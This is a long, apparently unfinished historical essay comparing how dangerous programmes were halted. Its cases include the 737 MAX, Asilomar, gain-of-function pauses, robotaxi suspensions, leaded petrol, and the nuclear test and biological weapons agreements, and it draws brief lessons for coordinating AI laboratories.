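Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, which helped sell the plane but also gave the company a reason to play down what was new.

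People at Boeing saw signs of trouble years before the first crash, a House of Representatives committee reported in 2020. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, a flight-control system, activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS could become dangerous if one sensor failed. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 told a colleague that MCAS was behaving wildly in the simulator. In 2018 a factory manager, Ed Pierson, urged Boeing to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes, though his warning did not concern MCAS.

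On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing soon identified MCAS as a factor and began work on new software. In December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and no other country grounded them.

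On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The next morning China's regulator became the first in the world to ground the model, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump that day to argue that the plane was safe. Canada and then the United States grounded it on 13 March. The United States allowed airlines to fly it again from November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

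The United States, where the Boeing 737 MAX was built, was one of the last major countries to ground it. The FAA said it had waited for satellite data linking the two crashes, and Canada cited similar data, so the delay was not necessarily a favour to Boeing. China may also have had mixed motives, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. Having many regulators did not help after the first crash, when all of them waited, but it did after the second, because any of them could ground the plane without American permission and each grounding put more pressure on the rest.

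### How far the pattern holds

| Case | Early warning | Halt | Delay | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBMK reactor | Leningrad accident, 1975 | July 1986 | More than 10 years | New RBMK stations | Existing reactors and some construction |
| Space shuttle | Pressure test, 1977 | January 1986 | More than 8 years | All flights, for 32 months | Redesign and testing |
| Chinese nuclear power | Regulator's warning, 2009 | March 2011 | About 2 years | New approvals, for 19 months | Most construction under way |
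| Boeing 737 MAX | Simulator test, 2012 | March 2019 | More than 6 years | US passenger flights, for 20 months | Production, until January 2020 |

The length of each delay depends on what counts as the first warning. Boeing's delay falls to less than five months if measured from the Lion Air crash, and the RBMK's is two and a half years if measured from the 1983 measurements. But in all four cases the halt came within months of a public disaster, and in three it came within days.

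Publicity seems to matter as much as harm in whether a state program stops. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The government evacuated roughly 10,000 people, hid the accident and kept the plant running. It also kept quiet about the release of radioactivity at the Leningrad nuclear power plant in 1975. Chernobyl was different, partly because instruments in Sweden picked up the fallout within two days.

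These cases do not suggest that states are much better or much worse than companies at noticing weak signals. Boeing had competitors, shareholders and an outside regulator, yet it did not act on its staff's warnings. Central command was not clearly faster after an accident either. China's cabinet took five days to suspend reactor approvals in 2011, while regulators around the world took three days to ground Boeing's plane.

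Because these disasters are famous, early warnings seem to fail more often than they do. Few people remember that NASA halted shuttle flights for four months in 2002 over cracked fuel liners, or that it halted them in the summer of 1990, when engineers could not find the source of hydrogen leaks on two shuttles.

Organisations also seem to stop more readily when they have set a limit in advance. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's last flight, NASA called off the launch because crosswinds at the emergency runway exceeded its written limit. NASA had no such limit for the temperature of the O-rings, so that evening it was up to the engineers to persuade their managers that the cold was dangerous.

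## How does research spread over many laboratories and companies stop?

When research is spread over many laboratories, any one of them can usually go ahead without the others' agreement, so a halt requires every laboratory to judge the danger correctly or obey someone who has. By contrast, after the second 737 MAX crash, any country's regulator could ground the plane without waiting for other regulators.

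### Five laboratories and one mistake

Suppose a project is dangerous, and each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) that at least one goes ahead. A single decision-maker with the same error rate would have a 10% chance of going ahead. If the project needed approval from all five laboratories, the chance would be 0.001% (0.1^5).

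Requiring more approvals also blocks more good projects. The table also assumes that each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe and useful project.

| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous project goes ahead | Chance that a safe project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five laboratories | 41% | 0.001% |
| One decision-maker | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
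| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They compared a polyarchy, in which any of several units can approve a project alone, with a hierarchy, in which a project approved by one unit must still get past the next. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how many proposals are bad and how serious each kind of mistake is. A bad project in most commercial research wastes some money, so a 41% error rate may be acceptable if almost nothing useful is missed, but it is far too high if one mistake could cause a pandemic. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to committees and included the cost of each extra evaluation.

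The unilateralist's curse is the same problem among people who all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named it and modeled it in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action to everyone, with a random error whose typical size is 1, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1, any one agent has about a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The harm arises because the highest estimate decides whether anyone acts, even though no agent is biased towards optimism.

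Agents who understand their position can correct for this. If they know that three others face the same choice, they can ask what the action would be worth if the other three had all judged it harmful. In one version of the model, an agent deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but each of four agents should act only on an estimate of at least 1. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw in every kind of agent. To make the correction, an agent needs some idea of how many others are deciding, which a laboratory may not have if its rivals work in secret.

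### Shared mistakes, pressure and vetoes

Laboratories often make the same mistakes because their scientists read the same papers and trained under the same people. Suppose that half of each laboratory's 10% error comes from a mistake that all five share. The chance that at least one goes ahead with a dangerous project falls from 41% to about 28%, which is closer to the 10% for a single laboratory. But the chance that all five approve the project rises from 0.001% to 5%, so shared error removes most of the apparent safety of requiring multiple approvals.

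The 10% error rate for a single decision-maker is also generous. The head of a crash program is under pressure to produce results, and may hear only the evidence that subordinates choose to pass on. If that pressure raised the error rate above 41%, five laboratories with error rates of 10% each would be safer. But competition puts pressure on laboratories too, and if it doubled their individual error rates to 20%, the chance that at least one of them went ahead would be 67%. Dispersed research therefore has a real disadvantage, but concluding that central control is safer would require evidence about how each arrangement affects judgement.

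Bostrom and colleagues recognised that vetoes create the reverse problem. If any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, as sometimes happens in the United Nations Security Council. They also conceded that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case against the theory mainly on this point. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have had too little unilateral action for other reasons. The historical objection seems strong for publishing ideas, because others can reject them. It is weaker for experiments that could release something nobody can take back, because a good average record offers little reassurance about that risk.

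Their remedies include sharing evidence before anyone acts, holding a majority vote and deferring to an existing institution. One of their examples is the moratorium that biologists adopted in 1974.

### The biologists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, called Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

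By 1973 the technique had become easy enough for many laboratories to use. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Other recombinant work could continue, though the letter urged caution with animal DNA.

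The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, in California. They disagreed about the size of the risk, and some wanted no rules at all. On the last evening, lawyers explained that laboratory workers who fell ill could sue, which by several accounts did much to make the scientists take the decision seriously. The participants agreed to let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions for those judged riskier. Scientists would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory for the riskier work, and would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

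The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH began to relax the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

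Berg later said that everyone had observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, so this rests on what scientists told one another, but historians have found no clear breach by a university laboratory. Several things made compliance easy:

- The field was small, and the people asking for the pause included leaders who were giving up their own experiments.
- The pause covered a few kinds of work and had a meeting at the end of it, so waiting cost a laboratory months rather than its future.
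- Most of the American laboratories depended on the same funder, which had the power to make the rules stick later.
- An accident would probably have harmed the scientists and their staff first.

There was also little money at stake in 1974. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the gene for insulin, a drug with an obvious market, and used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work according to the rules. One incident proves little, but it happened as the field was becoming commercial. AI companies that promise to hold back dangerous models face far stronger commercial pressure than the biologists did in 1974.

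The moratorium also did not restrain the Soviet government, which was setting up a secret organisation to apply the new genetics to biological weapons while Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. The organisers could not have known this. The pause worked among scientists who published their results and cared what their peers thought of them.

### Pausing research on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or other pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural strains are dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and more than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died.

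In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work. It lasted a year because governments needed more time to agree on conditions. As at Asilomar, few people could do the experiments, and they knew one another. But both teams had made the viruses that caused the alarm before the pause began, so it delayed only later experiments. Journals published the two teams' papers during the pause.

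The US government imposed the next pause. In the summer of 2014, a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax, another had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill. In October, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on flu and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and asked researchers with other sponsors to stop voluntarily. According to Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, the pause halted 21 projects, and the agency later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new review process replaced it.

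To pause funding, an agency must decide which projects the pause covers, and the researchers know their projects best. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that sponsored coronavirus research in Wuhan, whether its plan to build hybrid viruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that the hybrids were unlikely to be more dangerous to people. The NIH accepted this on the condition that work would stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, but EcoHealth disputed this.

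President Trump ordered a broader stop in May 2025. In an executive order, he directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a permanent policy within 120 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July, more than 14 months after the order. Agencies then had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to put it into effect.

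Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research and its critics, reports that 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy covers all pathogens instead of a short list, and bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. It also covers mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. A new board, independent of the agencies that award grants, will review doubtful proposals. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years.

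Scientists disagree about whether the new policy stops the right work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, according to the article on Huxiu. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the bans would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. The high share of tuberculosis projects gives the critics some support, because tuberculosis, though deadly, is an unlikely source of the sudden pandemic that governments feared when they first paused this research.

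The US Government wrote that such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but its ban covers only work with federal support. This leaves a larger gap for privately funded research. CIDRAP reported that the policy only calls for officials from several agencies to explore further rules or laws for that research. In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an earlier covid virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected. The earlier virus had killed all the mice infected with it, so the university denied having made anything more dangerous. It also said that it had not needed federal permission because it had paid for the experiment itself.

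Nobody knows how much other private work the pauses missed. Any American laboratory must register if it holds certain listed pathogens, but no public register lists privately funded gain-of-function experiments. Rules for companies that make DNA to order have a similar gap. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, urges Congress to extend order screening beyond federally funded science.

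Governments can stop research quickly by withholding money, as the United States did in 2014 before anyone was hurt. This power is greatest where one funder dominates, and it would do little in a field like AI, where private companies pay for most of the work.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars show that a company can move its research instead of stopping when the government does not control its money. In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. The most permissive state thus decided whether testing could continue. Bostrom and colleagues warned of a similar outcome between countries, where research moves to the country with the most favourable rules if each country makes its own.

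On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the person at the wheel was watching a television programme on a phone. Five days before the crash, a manager warned Uber's executives by email that the cars were having too many accidents and that some of the drivers were poorly trained.

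Uber stopped all its tests on public roads within a day. Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there eight days after the crash, and Uber settled with some of Herzberg's family that same week. Prosecutors later decided the company was not criminally liable, and the person at the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh after nine months. In 2020 it stopped developing its own self-driving cars and handed the business to a competitor, Aurora, along with a $400 million investment.

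Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. In August 2023 California let it charge for rides around the clock. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet, but this slowdown did not last. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

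The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had withheld the part of the video showing the dragging. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to do so over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Two days after the California suspension, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the technical work to driver assistance for ordinary cars.

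Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, halted its freeway rides before anyone was hurt. It had opened them to the public in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past signs into closed construction zones in Phoenix six times. Its safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator. Waymo stopped the freeway rides in May. It also recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* It resumed freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

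The repair did not work well enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working.

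California had no authority outside the state, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to carry passengers on city streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all its driverless miles, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safe around freeway road crews.

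### Licences, lawsuits and reputation

California issued the clearest orders to stop, using its licensing power. The state suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash and restricted Waymo six days after its cars entered the closure. A licence also puts the burden of proof on the company. Associated Press reported that Waymo will be banned from freeways until it shows it has fixed the problem.

Lawsuits and fines are harder to credit with stopping this research. Cruise's publicly announced penalties came to about $2 million, a tiny fraction of what General Motors had spent on it. Its reported settlement with the injured woman was several times larger, but still small for such a company. Companies may be more careful if they expect to pay for a death, but Uber did not act on its manager's email despite that risk.

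Reputation probably explains why all three companies stopped in places where no regulator had told them to. A robotaxi company needs the next city's consent and willing passengers. A voluntary stop may also persuade other regulators not to impose one. These motives are stronger when a video shows a particular company's car doing something alarming than when customers cannot tell whose product did the harm.

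When one company stopped, others kept running self-driving cars. Waymo launched a commercial taxi service near Phoenix nine months after Herzberg's death, while Uber's cars were still off the road. Waymo also kept driving in San Francisco when Cruise lost its permits, and by November 2026 it operated in 15 metropolitan areas. This may have been a good result, if the safer company survived. But a danger common to every company's cars would have required a halt across the industry, and neither customers nor the threat of a lawsuit produced one.

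### Half a century of leaded petrol

General Motors also had a part in one of the slowest halts on record. In 1921 its researchers found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Lead was a well-known poison, and public health experts warned at once about putting it into the exhaust of every car. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing the compound, some of them in violent delirium. Newspapers covered the deaths widely, and several cities and states banned the fuel.

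The Ethyl Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, stopped selling the additive in May 1925, about seven months after the deaths. A government committee then examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over a few months. In January 1926 it found no good reason to ban leaded petrol if factories and garages handled the additive carefully. The committee warned that wider use over many years might reveal harm that its short study could not, and it recommended further research. Sales resumed that year, and the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

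The workers had died within days, in one place, from a product that everyone could name. Among the public, the fuel slightly raised the level of lead in almost everyone's blood, which slowed children's mental development and raised adults' blood pressure. No parent could trace a child's difficulties to a particular company's petrol, so there was nobody to sue and no scandal to damage sales. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical scientist, argued that critics should first prove that the fuel was harming the public, which was difficult while the companies supplied most of the data.

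Independent evidence came in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first rules to reduce lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after the government first held a conference on the danger. By then General Motors wanted lead removed. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and it planned to meet new limits on exhaust fumes with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Converters became common in American cars in the 1975 model year.

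Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. The United States banned the fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

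## What happened when rival states agreed to stop?

Nobody can order a nuclear power to stop testing bombs the way California could order Waymo off its freeways. Rival states have to agree to stop, and then each must either trust the others or find a way to check on them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1958, and in 1972 they signed a treaty giving up biological weapons. The Soviet government gave a day's notice before ending the test moratorium, but it secretly violated the biological weapons treaty for 17 years.

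### Three separate promises

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, nearly twice as powerful as its makers expected, showered radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Fallout became a political issue around the world.

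President Eisenhower wanted to stop nuclear testing, partly because he thought other countries saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, opposed him. In March 1958 a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe gave him a military argument for a halt. The panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of that year, so a ban would preserve its lead.

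On 31 March, just after completing a series of tests, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would hold no more if the other powers also stopped. The Americans and British went ahead with their planned tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*.

That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether they could catch a country cheating on a test ban. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. The Americans stopped at the end of October, and the Soviets stopped after two more tests in November.

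Each government announced its own halt, although nobody had signed a treaty or built the 170 posts. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. That December he declared the country free to resume testing but voluntarily continued the halt. A year later Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told Parliament that Britain would not test while the Geneva talks remained useful (Hansard (1960)).

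### What foreign instruments could detect

A bomb that explodes in the open air sends sound waves and radioactive debris across borders, but a small underground explosion is harder to identify because it can look like an earthquake. Early in 1959 the American government announced that, based on its latest underground tests, explosions and earthquakes were much harder to tell apart than the Geneva scientists had thought. The Soviet delegation was right to dispute the figures. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes happen in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

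The physicist Albert Latter also showed how a country might muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. In theory, this could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like a half-kiloton one. Hiding even ten kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, and John McCloy, who advised the government on disarmament, thought digging one would be almost impossible.

The Americans proposed sending inspectors to a sample of the tremors that instruments could not identify. In 1960 they asked for about 20 visits a year, which they expected to cover a fifth of these tremors. The Soviets offered three. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten, and President Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviets would not go above three.

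The table shows how much these numbers mattered for a hypothetical country with 100 unexplained tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests. It assumes that inspectors choose which tremors to investigate at random and always recognise a test site when they visit one.

| Inspections a year | Who would accept this number | Chance of catching at least one of five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | United States, 1960 | 68% |
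| 8 | United States, early 1963 | 35% |
| 5 | Kennedy, privately | 23% |
| 3 | Soviet Union | 14% |

Inspectors with good intelligence would do better than this, and improved seismology was reducing the number of unexplained tremors. The Americans also disagreed among themselves about how much certainty they needed. Eisenhower wanted only enough risk of discovery to deter cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that nobody could evade.

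Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

### Keeping the laboratories ready

Within a year of the halt, many of the testing experts at Los Alamos had moved to other work. In June 1959, the laboratory's designers warned that several weapons in or about to enter service might not be safe. An accident that set off a bomb's ordinary explosive at the wrong point might cause a nuclear explosion.

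To investigate, they proposed exploding devices that contained too little uranium or plutonium for a real nuclear blast. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted his staff to be confident that the work was honest and that the president understood it. Eisenhower approved, and the government decided that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

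From January 1960 Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments underground. The largest released nuclear energy equal to 0.4 pounds of high explosive. The government did not announce them, and they went almost unnoticed until Eisenhower's science adviser published a memoir in 1976. The experiments also restored some of the laboratory's ability to test. On 7 August 1961, more than three weeks before the Soviets resumed, Kennedy approved raising laboratory experiments to one ton, according to a list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*.

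Britain continued what it called minor trials in the Australian desert. They included 31 "Vixen A" trials between 1959 and 1961, according to the University of Melbourne, and a more dangerous "Vixen B" series that began in 1960. These trials tested what would happen to a nuclear weapon in an accident, and they scattered 22 kilograms of plutonium (Ruff, 2022, *British testing in Australia*). Much of the truth came out only through an Australian Royal Commission in 1985.

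The Soviet Union kept its weapon designers in a closed town with high pay and little contact with the outside world. Kennedy thought this gave the Soviets an advantage. In a March 1962 speech, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said that "in a society of free choice" a government could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He was defending his own decision to test, so he had reason to stress the problem. The United States exploded a bomb underground ten days after he gave the order in September 1961, but took more than seven months to start testing in the atmosphere.

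### How the Soviet Union resumed

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would resume. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note warning that testing would damage the disarmament talks and help the Americans improve their weapons. Khrushchev rebuked him for half an hour over dinner and told him to leave politics to the specialists. Sakharov was the only scientist there to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, and he then obeyed the order.

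Sixteen days later Khrushchev met McCloy, who had come to Moscow for disarmament talks. Khrushchev said he had told Kennedy in June, "[If] you begin tests, we will follow you", according to the Soviet record, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1961). He did not mention that he had already decided to test first.

The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb the next day. American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion. On 30 October the Soviets set off a bomb of at least 50 megatons, the most powerful ever built (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

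Khrushchev told Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru that he was responding to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). The two blocs were then in a crisis over Berlin, and the Soviet military had been pressing for tests. A Soviet diplomat also pointed out that the United States had tested many more weapons. Bethe had recommended a halt partly because it would preserve the American lead, and for the same reason the Soviet Union had less to gain from continuing the halt.

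The Americans might soon have ended the moratorium themselves. In early August Kennedy told his National Security Council that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. Public opinion held him back more than it did Khrushchev. The monitoring system had been able to detect explosions in the air, but detection could not stop a government that was willing to be seen testing.

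### The 1963 test ban

Kennedy decided not to rely on promises again, and said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* in January 1963 that the United States had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". After the Cuban missile crisis both sides wanted a treaty, but they still could not agree on inspections. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect them with its own instruments. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

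The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, accepted it on condition that underground testing continued and monitoring improved. Some Soviet weapon designers also favoured the treaty. Viktor Adamskii, a physicist at their main laboratory, later described how he and his colleagues urged their leaders to accept a ban on all but underground tests because they were worried about fallout (Adamskii).

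None of the three countries tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. As Burr and Montford point out, the treaty largely ended the superpowers' fallout but made underground testing routine, so it did little to slow their development of new weapons. The treaty covered the tests that were easiest to detect, but the militaries could also mostly replace these tests with underground ones, so its success does not show that verification alone would have been enough.

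### The biological weapons treaty and Biopreparat

Britain presented a draft treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles when he gave up the American weapons that November. The British draft banned research on the weapons and provided for on-site inspection. The Americans and Soviets removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to Congress by a historian of the program. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, banned making or keeping the weapons. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

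At the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own program. It set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used new genetic techniques to make germs deadlier and harder to treat. Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 sites between them. At least seven or eight were standby factories that together could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the program had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems.

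### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores through a faulty air filter. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. The United States asked for an explanation but had no right to inspect the plant. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible.

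Two local pathologists hid tissue samples taken from the victims, and the samples showed that these people had breathed in the spores. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran up to four kilometres south of the plant. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

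Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed the germ's genome from the tissue of two victims. It was closely related to a Russian vaccine strain and showed no sign of genetic engineering. An earlier study, *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, fits reports that the military's strain came from a rodent caught in the city of Kirov in the 1950s. Because the strain was natural, genetic evidence alone could not rule out contaminated meat as the cause of the outbreak. The map and the pathologists' findings are much stronger evidence of a leak.

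### How the program came to light

Sverdlovsk had exposed only one plant. The scale of the program became clear in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, the American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close the program. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Kremlin documents show that officials chose to keep concealing the program even after the defection, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

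Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party's regional chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. In 1992 he admitted the program had existed and promised to abolish it. But he left the officials who ran it in place, and further defectors reported that the work continued. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British inspectors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Western aid helped turn the Biopreparat sites to civilian work, and foreigners could see the results. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so Leitenberg could not say whether the weapons work there had ever stopped.

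### Why Soviet officials doubted the American halt

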